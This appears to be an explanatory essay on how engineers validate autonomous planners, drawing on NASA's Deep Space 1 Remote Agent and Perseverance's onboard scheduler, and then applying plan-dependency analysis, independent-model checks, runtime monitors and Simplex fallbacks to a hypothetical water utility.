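NASA has flown several planners that make a plan and start carrying it out before anyone on Earth can approve it. Two have detailed public records. One ran for about two days on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, and the other has scheduled the Perseverance rover's activities on Mars since October 2023. In both cases, engineers checked the domain model, constraints and goals, and let the onboard planner set the timetable.

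### Testing the planner on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 an AI system called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, the first time an AI system had controlled a NASA spacecraft. Its planner took a list of goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or firing the ion engine, and a description of the spacecraft's current state. It then searched for a plan that broke none of the constraints in its domain model. A separate program, the executive, carried out the plan, and nobody could intervene between planning and execution.

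In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe how they tried to make this safe. Every plan is acceptable if the mission's requirements are complete and correct, the domain model guarantees them, and the planner follows the model. They thought no general method could prove that a model guarantees the requirements, though proofs might be possible for some requirements, so they tested the model instead.

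Spacecraft engineers reviewed the requirements in English. The testers wrote the same requirements in formal logic, and a program called an oracle checked every test plan against them. The oracle also checked that the planner had enforced the constraints in its own model. The separate list of requirements mattered because checking plans only against the model would miss any mistakes in the model. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the list might have been incomplete and the English might not have matched the logic.

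They described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera and the length of each turn. Even the few values they chose for each parameter could be combined in about 30 billion ways, before excluding combinations that couldn't occur. They used 126 cases, chosen so that every possible pair of values appeared in at least one. In another 119 cases, they changed a single value from a case that was known to work, so that if the planner failed, they would know which value had caused the failure.

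Some further tests brought the total to 289 cases, which took six work-weeks to run and analyze. Running them took only about half a day. The testers spent three weeks updating and debugging the tests, largely because the model and the planner's interfaces kept changing, and a week and a half reading the results. The oracle could detect that a plan broke a requirement, but a person had to work out why.

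| Kind of bug | Found by the two main test sets | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 32 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 42 | 9 |
| Interfaces with other software | 28 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 27 | 30 |

The two main sets found 88% of the bugs in the first two rows, but only half of the interface and engine bugs. These percentages exclude bugs that nobody found, and Smith and colleagues say they had no objective measure of how reliable the finished planner was.

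They found one fault by luck while integrating the software. It depended on the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation session, and the time needed to turn from the thrusting direction towards the first asteroid. Testing every pair of values can miss a fault that needs three particular values at once. An equation relating the three durations would have shown where to test, but someone would have had to derive it from the model.

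The testers had also misjudged how widely some values could vary. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the planner tests assumed the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but real turns could take over an hour.

### A late change of goals

Most of the testing covered variations on two sets of goals, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. In early March 1999, just over two months before the flight, the project's managers were worried about the camera's temperature and told the team not to switch it off. They also wanted only about 12 hours of thrusting. The team compressed the six-day scenario into two days.

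This removed the slack between activities, so the planner had to undo more of its choices and sometimes ran out of time. Smith and colleagues write in one passage that the new goals exposed no new bugs, but in another that those goals caused new failures to find a plan. Nayak and colleagues' account supports the second statement.

By then even fixing a bug was risky, because the team had little time to retest the whole system. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed software changes, including six of the last ten. The team often left a known bug in place and chose goals and settings that would avoid it.

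The team designed the two-day scenario so that the planner should always be able to find a plan, even if it had to replan after a failure. To check this, they worked out 25 moments at which a later start would change the plan's structure, and ran 88 tests around them. The tests revealed two more bugs. The team estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, and prepared procedures in case it did. Reviewing inputs this way was much more demanding than reading a list of goals, because it required detailed knowledge of how the planner searched.

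### The flight

Remote Agent started on 17 May. Its telemetry soon showed the planner searching along a different path from the one it had followed on the ground. The file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the one on the test computer, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan, but not from the inputs the engineers had approved and tested.

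The next morning, Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine. The fault was in the executive, where two parts of the program were each waiting for the other. The fault depended on exact timing and had not appeared in ground testing, despite thousands of opportunities. Controllers stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete.

Within about ten hours, the team had designed and tested a new six-hour scenario and a repair for the executive. The project's managers accepted the scenario but refused the repair, which they thought needed more testing. During the second run, some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly aborted the engine start and completed its remaining objectives.

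The planner showed no faults in flight. The failures came from code around the part that people had carefully specified, as they did in the verified software that Fonseca and colleagues examined. But two days are too short to show much about the planner's reliability, and engineers hadn't relied on the inputs alone. They had studied hundreds of test plans, and specialists had reviewed records of the commands that Remote Agent issued in the expected scenarios.

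### What Perseverance's operators send

Earlier Mars rovers followed fixed timetables. If an activity ran over its allotted time, it could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it, so operators allowed plenty of time for each. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) write in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* that operators chose durations long enough that such cancellations would happen in fewer than one plan in 100.

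This caution wasted time and energy. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) reports that activities on Curiosity, Perseverance's predecessor, took 28% less time than predicted on average. The rover then had to wait for the next scheduled start, often awake. On Perseverance, even an idle computer uses energy faster than the rover's power source supplies it.

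Perseverance's operators now send a list of activities, each with a priority, an expected duration and a range of permitted start times. They also state which activities depend on others, the lowest acceptable battery charge and the highest acceptable power use. The planner chooses the start times and decides when the rover wakes, sleeps and heats its motors. People still decide what each activity contains.

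The planner is deliberately simple. It takes the activities in order of priority, gives each one a time that satisfies the constraints, and doesn't move it again during that round of scheduling. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) explains that this makes the planner less able to find the best schedule, but it needs much less computation. The planner has to share a 133-megahertz processor with the rest of the rover's software.

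The planner's inputs can be hard to interpret. In one test, activity B ran so long that activity C had no time to start. What happened to the next activity, D, depended on how its requirement was worded. If D required C to have "finished", the planner dropped D too. If D required C to have "finished or not been scheduled", D went ahead.

Suppose activity B may run only if activity X has not been scheduled. Under another rule, the software treats that condition as false if X doesn't appear in the current plan or either of the last two, even though X has not been scheduled. Someone who read the condition as ordinary English would expect B to run. The engineers tested this case and required the ground software to offer operators simple choices instead of making them construct such conditions themselves.

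### Simulations and a gradual rollout

Parjan and Gaines report that the tests for the first release covered 154 requirements in 32 groups and uncovered 57 anomalies. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives slightly different totals, including 182 test cases and 59 problem reports. The team fixed some problems in software and dealt with others by giving operators a new rule to follow. Several of the critical problems involved heating.

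The testers had an advantage the Deep Space 1 team lacked, because Perseverance had already worked on Mars for about 500 Martian days under fixed timetables. They converted its old plans to the new format and ran them in simulation. Reich and Chien say these real plans replaced a formal campaign of randomized tests, which would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

The team also considered simulating many possible schedules before approving each plan. In *Validation of Flight and Ground Autonomous Scheduling*, Chien, Agrawal and Chi (2019) used randomized simulations of a day's events to choose settings, such as priorities, that would keep the planner from dropping mandatory activities. But operators eventually chose to simulate only the most likely schedule, approve the inputs, and respond if something goes wrong, according to Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025)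 in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*.

Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is generally enough because the constraints leave little room for surprises. Most cameras work in daylight, for example, and several instruments can't operate at the same time. Operators also don't send plans with very different possible outcomes, so they won't expect a drive and find the next day that the rover drilled a rock instead.

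Perseverance's operators do see a plan before they approve the inputs, though the rover may follow a different one. Their ground software uses the same scheduling algorithm as the rover. If the software can't schedule an activity, a tool called Crosscheck identifies the conflicting constraints and suggests which ones to relax. The plan operators see is still an imperfect prediction, partly because the mission uses three models of the rover's power and hasn't reconciled them.

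The team introduced the planner in stages, an approach that *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) calls "crawl, walk, run". After trials with a near-identical rover on Earth, the planner controlled Perseverance for about 30 minutes in 2023, using dummy activities that moved no machinery. A second trial added communications and sleep, and a third gave the planner a full Martian day of real work. More than 150 staff took part in training.

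When regular use began in October 2023, activities could start early or late but had to stay in order. The planner could reorder them or add optional ones only later. For about six months, a specialist in the planner's behaviour helped the operations team plan each day and examine the results. The team was also ready to return to fixed timetables and expected to do so at the first sign of odd thermal behaviour.

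### More than 700 days on Mars

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had handled more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days. The rover had carried out more than 12,000 activities, driven over 20 kilometres and collected more than ten rock cores. It revised its schedule 16 times a day on average. In an earlier talk with the same title, covering the first two years, Chien (2025) reports that no anomaly had made the team go back to fixed timetables.

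The earlier talk's figures work out to about 28 rounds of scheduling for every plan that people approved. But Waldram reports that preparing each plan took an average of 6.5 hours, so the operators were still doing more than checking a few settings.

Between October 2023 and March 2025, the mission recorded 159 incidents, 25 of them connected with the new system. Engineers caught far more of the problems on the ground than on the rover. Waldram links six of the incidents to failed activities. In a breakdown that also totals six, 3.5 are due to flaws in the thermal data that people prepare for the planner, 1.5 to the planner's software and one to a ground process. The numbers are small, but mistakes in the inputs seem to have caused more trouble in flight than mistakes in the planner. New scripts produce much of the thermal data, and someone has to check it by hand.

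Some difficulties came from constraints that the old timetables had satisfied without anyone stating them. Suppose the rover has to take some pictures and then start a drive before a deadline. A fixed timetable left a gap after the pictures in case they took too long. The new planner can close that gap, so operators may have to give the pictures a cutoff time so that they don't delay the drive. Similarly, if an activity that needs heating has less than 15 minutes of flexibility in its start time, the ground software adds a helper activity that makes the rover wake and begin heating 20 minutes earlier. This uses energy but makes the planner less likely to drop the activity after a small delay.

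The planner also kept within a battery limit in a way that wasted energy the mission wanted to save. The battery charges while the rover sleeps, and the planner must not let the charge exceed a set maximum. When the battery is nearly full, the planner keeps the computer awake to use up the surplus. Waldram notes that this leaves the battery with less charge than if the rover slept and sent the surplus through a resistor.

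Operators sometimes know that a model is wrong and work around it. The ground power model is pessimistic, so it often predicts too little energy for extra observations. Operators can mark these observations as optional, which stops the ground model from counting them, and the rover runs them if it has enough energy. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the number of other activities. This works because the model usually underestimates the available energy and the rover can measure its own battery. If the model had been too optimistic, marking observations as optional would have filled plans with ones that the rover had to drop.

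### Simple planners in a familiar world

Neither planner was very likely to choose a plan because of an error in its inputs. Deep Space 1's planner looked for a plan without conflicts rather than the best one, and Perseverance's places activities one at a time. Hazelrig and colleagues say that operators learn to expect most activities to start as early as permitted, even when a later start would save energy. A planner that compared a million complete schedules and returned the highest-scoring one would be much more likely to choose a schedule whose score was too high because of an error in the inputs.

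The engineers also knew a great deal about what they were modelling. They had built both vehicles and could test copies of the hardware on Earth. Temperatures on Mars are unpredictable, but the engineers didn't have to model people who might change their habits in response to the rover's schedule. A model of a water network would have to predict how residents behave as well as how the pumps perform.

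If something went wrong, both spacecraft could usually stop and wait. Deep Space 1 could remain in an idle state indefinitely, and a single command could disable Remote Agent. Perseverance has separate fault protection and a safe mode. A water utility can't wait in the same way, because customers keep drawing water when the pumps stop.

Perseverance's record is long for a planner on a spacecraft, but it can't rule out rare disasters. If none of 400 similar plans causes serious damage, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 133, by the 3/n rule at 95% confidence. Counting every revised schedule separately would give a much lower figure, but schedules made from the same inputs share the same errors. Confidence in the planner therefore has to rest partly on the tests, the fault protection and the years of earlier plans.

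The team also chose not to use some of the planner's features. The software can extend an activity for as long as time and energy allow, or replace it with a more ambitious version when resources are plentiful. Waldram explains that these features weren't useful enough to justify the work of testing them and preparing operators to use them. A faster computer could run a planner that searched more thoroughly and saved more energy. But the 12,000 activities completed so far would be weak evidence for trusting that planner with the same inputs, because it could find schedules the present one would never produce.

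## What is left to check once the plan exists?

A world model predicts what would follow from every plan, but the utility carries out only one. If every prediction that plan depends on is right, events will go as the model predicts, however many errors it contains about other plans. Those errors may make the utility miss a cheaper schedule, but they don't put anyone's water at risk. So once a plan exists, reviewers can find the predictions it depends on and check those instead of the whole model.

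### Finding what a plan depends on

Suppose the input review missed two errors in the water model: it overrates pump 17 at low flow, and it omits the non-return valve at pump 23. The planner returns a schedule that switches off every pump feeding tank 8 from noon until six. The district uses 100 cubic metres an hour, or 600 over those six hours, but the tank holds only 500. The other 100 must flow backwards through pump 23, which is idle, so the plan works only if at least 17 cubic metres an hour can flow that way.

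A program can repeat this for every limit and work out how far each figure could change before the plan breaks a limit or costs more than the old routine.

| The model predicts | The plan fails if the true figure is | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 17 is 95% efficient at 50 litres per second | Below 80% | No readings below 180 litres per second |
| 100 cubic metres an hour flow back through pump 23 | Below 17 | None, because the pump is new |
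| One district draws at most 1,100 cubic metres an hour | Above 1,200 | A recorded peak of 900 |

An engineer inspects the two pumps identified in the table and finds that pump 17 draws 70 kilowatts at 50 litres per second, instead of the predicted 26, and that pump 23 has a valve. The engineers correct both inputs and run the planner again, without having to judge whether the schedule looked sensible.

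Fritz automates the backward reasoning in *Monitoring the Execution of Optimal Plans*. The program labels each step of a plan with the conditions that the remaining steps need. To check that the plan is still the best, it must also label the rejected alternatives, since a change in the world can make one of them better than the chosen plan. Fritz took nine planning problems and changed one number at a time by up to 50%, which gave 2,574 cases. In 545 cases, the change affected nothing relevant to the choice of plan. The plan stopped working in 105 cases and was no longer the best in another 344. It remained the best in about five-sixths of all cases. The problems were far smaller than a regional water network, but they show how few of a model's numbers may matter to one plan.

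This also makes frequent replanning easier to review. Once engineers have tested pump 17 at low flow, the result stays in the model. A program can compare each of the day's 48 schedules with the list of checked predictions and alert people only when a schedule depends on a prediction that isn't on the list.

But the method can find only what the model contains. The model doesn't predict chlorine levels, so the method won't show that chlorine may run low when a plan leaves water standing in the hill tanks.

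### Correcting the inputs and planning again

Suppose ten of the 40 efficiency curves overrate pumps at low flow. After the engineers correct pump 17's curve, the cheapest schedule may run pump 9 at low flow instead, and they could spend ten rounds finding the errors one by one. Tracing the first error to its cause would be quicker. If someone drew all the curves as straight lines through readings at normal flow, the engineers should test every pump.

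Correcting the source of an error can remove many bad plans at once. When Tian and colleagues corrected the position data for their Wall task, the share of solved problems that the planner then lost fell from 52% to 5%.

The loop can stop when the plan depends only on predictions that people have checked. Nobody can say in advance how many rounds that will take, and a utility that needs a schedule by midnight may have to stop before then.

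Rejecting a plan and asking for another without correcting anything is much riskier, because repeated rejections select for a plan that looks acceptable. Suppose a fault in the model makes all the top-scoring plans harmful, and a reviewer mistakes one harmful plan in 20 for a good one. If the planner keeps offering its next-best plan, the chance that the reviewer has approved a harmful one passes 50% at the 14th plan.

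Reviewers who correct the inputs only when a plan looks odd will miss faults that lead to ordinary-looking plans, which is a milder form of the same problem. A commenter on *Detect Goodhart and shut down* suggests that when a plan fails a held-back check, the organisation should start again, and perhaps replace whoever wrote the specification. That would discourage people from adjusting the inputs until a plan passes.

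### Tests that need no judgement of the plan

A utility can score the finished plan on a second model that the planner never used. Among a million schedules whose predicted daily costs have a typical error of $100, the apparent cheapest will cost about $490 more than predicted. A second model with independent errors of the same size would reveal that gap, give or take $100, which is hard to miss. If the two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average gap shrinks to

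$$(1-\rho) \times \$490$$

At $\rho = 0.8$ that is $98, with a spread of $60, and the utility could easily dismiss it. The second model also stops being independent evidence if people send it many plans and pick the one it scores best.

Experiments with robots and simulated agents show that the check depends heavily on the second model. *Verify2Act* (2026) describes a robot system that predicts the outcome of each proposed plan and rejects those that seem to miss the goal. When the system used its own world model, every plan it carried out was correct. When it used a different one, it couldn't verify 38% of the plans within its replanning limit and ran them anyway. Those plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the plans it had verified, so passing the check did not make a plan more likely to succeed.

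Copies of a model are a poor check on its plans. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues retrained the predictor four times and penalised plans on which the five versions disagreed. This raised the success rate from 39% to 61%, compared with 82% when they corrected the data. The penalty presumably helped less because all five versions had learned from the same wrong positions.

Tian and colleagues did better with a different kind of check. They trained a small network to estimate the total action between two successive states, and the planner marked down any plan whose actions were much larger than its predicted states implied. This raised success to 76% and required no knowledge of the faulty data. It did not significantly help planners that rarely lost a working plan, and on one task success fell from 67% to 52%.

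Another test is to change the inputs slightly and see how the plan changes. The investor who short-sold one of two nearly identical shares could have found the problem this way, because moving each estimated return by one percentage point turns that extreme portfolio into equal holdings. *A Study on the Optimal Design of Isothermal Experiments in Predictive Microbiology* (2025) applies the test to an optimised schedule for measuring bacterial growth. The schedule stayed efficient across the plausible range of two inputs but lost much more efficiency when a third, the delay before growth starts, was wrong, especially if the estimate was too low. A reviewer of that schedule should therefore check the delay first.

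Some errors that matter to a plan would pass the usual acceptance tests. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) reports a model whose damping could be wrong by 5% without any of the experiments showing an error distinguishable from noise. If a plan depended on the damping, engineers would have to design a new experiment, because repeating the old ones would not help.

Changing one input at a time also misses the effects of combinations. If either of two pumps can keep a tank full, the plan still works if one pump fails but not if both do.

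Once reviewers have the plan, they can also calculate the ratio in Ross and Bagnell's theorem, which measures how far the plan departs from the records of past practice. The theorem gives no guarantee for a schedule that runs pump 17 at low flow, because the records contain no examples of that. A large ratio means that reviewers can't rely on the records to support the plan. The plan may still be good, since any real improvement on past practice may also have a large ratio.

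### Monitors and fallback controllers

The earlier checks will miss some errors, so engineers also check the model while the plan runs. The water model predicts 500 cubic metres in tank 8 at one o'clock, but the gauge reads 400. A runtime monitor compares the two and raises an alarm four hours before the tank would run dry.

Several recent systems check a plan's predictions while carrying it out. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), the robot attaches an expected result to each step of its plan. If it expects two glued blocks to rise together and they separate, it stops, and may then gather more information or rewrite its simulator. The game-playing agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* uses a program that halts a plan at the first wrong prediction, but the agent could bypass it and act directly. ModelPlex, a method for deriving monitors from safety proofs, avoids this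 weakness. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), its monitor sits between the controller and the machinery and can veto a command.

After an alarm, a backup has to take over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance but not fully verified controller runs the system until a monitor hands control to a simpler backup. In an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. For tank 8, it could be a switch that starts a supply pump.

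The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. If a district uses $d$ cubic metres an hour, readings arrive every $t_r$ hours and the supply pump takes $t_s$ hours to start, the backup has to take over while the tank still holds at least

$$V = d\,(t_r + t_s)$$

With hourly readings and a half-hour start, that is 150 cubic metres. The pump must also deliver at least 100 cubic metres an hour, or the level will keep falling.

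Even the backup can be hard to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that verification with checks made while the system runs. They prove the arrangement safe and apply it to simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, which avoid collisions even though their neural-network controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands. Those checks still need a model. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that a fallback design stayed safe in simulation. Tests on a physical vehicle then revealed dynamics missing from the model, and the engineers had to add a safety margin.

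### Approval for a short time

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for only a short period. When that period runs out, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so such a system needs a trustworthy backup. In their driving example, the backup has a smaller safety specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings.

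Ammann argues that guarantees over short periods can be very useful. With a Simplex design, engineers have to show repeatedly that the backup could still recover the system a couple of steps from now, but they don't have to prove that the planner will be safe indefinitely.

The utility could approve one day's schedule at a time and return to simple level switches if nobody renews the approval by midnight. This helps only if each renewal uses new measurements, because checking tomorrow's schedule against the same faulty curve repeats the mistake. Daily approval can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Leaving a hill tank untouched is acceptable for one day but not for four in a row.

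### If the plan has a guarantee, why monitor it?

The proof holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. Ammann therefore includes monitoring in her programme as an extra layer of defence, although Hatfield-Dodds objects that it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee.

One program in Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars, steers and brakes the car along a planned path. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, proved that a simplified model of that program stays near its path and can reach its next target point, then measured how often recorded simulated drives met the conditions the proof assumes. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, 84% of the stretches of driving met every condition in a simple simulator, and 77% did in a more detailed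 one. All of those stretches reached their targets. The proof doesn't cover the other stretches, and the figures leave out drives that failed without producing a log, including 19 of 163 in the detailed simulator.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that the word "guarantee" suggests more than a conditional proof can give, and nobody should quote the probability in such a proof as the chance that a plan is safe. Both the proof and the monitor are still worth keeping, because Ishii's tests used the proof to identify what to monitor and the monitor to find where the proof applied.

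A good fallback also reduces how much people have to trust the world model. If a level switch reliably refills tank 8, the model's error about pump 23 at worst wastes some electricity. A plan that can't be reversed, such as demolishing an old treatment works, has no such fallback, so its safety depends almost entirely on the inputs.

### Errors that a monitor notices too late

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends giving every monitored assumption a signal, a threshold, a required response and a deadline, because an alarm is useless if it comes too late for anyone to intervene safely. Monitoring would catch some errors in the water model only after any realistic deadline had passed. If a valve closes too quickly, the pressure surge can burst a pipe within seconds, before the next reading. Laboratory tests for bacteria take about a day, so people will have drunk the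 water before the results arrive.

Even a perfect monitor observes an error only through its physical effects. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that its monitors detect a violation as early as possible, but its guarantee of recovery assumes that the fallback takes over when the violation starts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, therefore treat detection and recovery as separate outcomes, and note that a correct alarm can come too late for the backup to work. They add that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause is a wrong model, an old reading or a command that the equipment never carried out. An engineer who wrongly blames the gauge on tank 8 could lose the four hours in which the pump would have helped.

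A monitor may also miss a real problem. If a closed valve keeps the pressure high at a gauge while the street beyond has no water, the reading matches the prediction. The monitor can miss gradual change too, when the model keeps adapting to it. Suppose residents' new roof tanks raise night-time demand by 1% a week, and the utility updates its forecast every week. The forecast is never wrong by more than about 1%, so an alarm set at 5% never sounds, but after a year demand is 68% higher. To detect this rise, the monitor would have to compare each new forecast with the one people originally approved.
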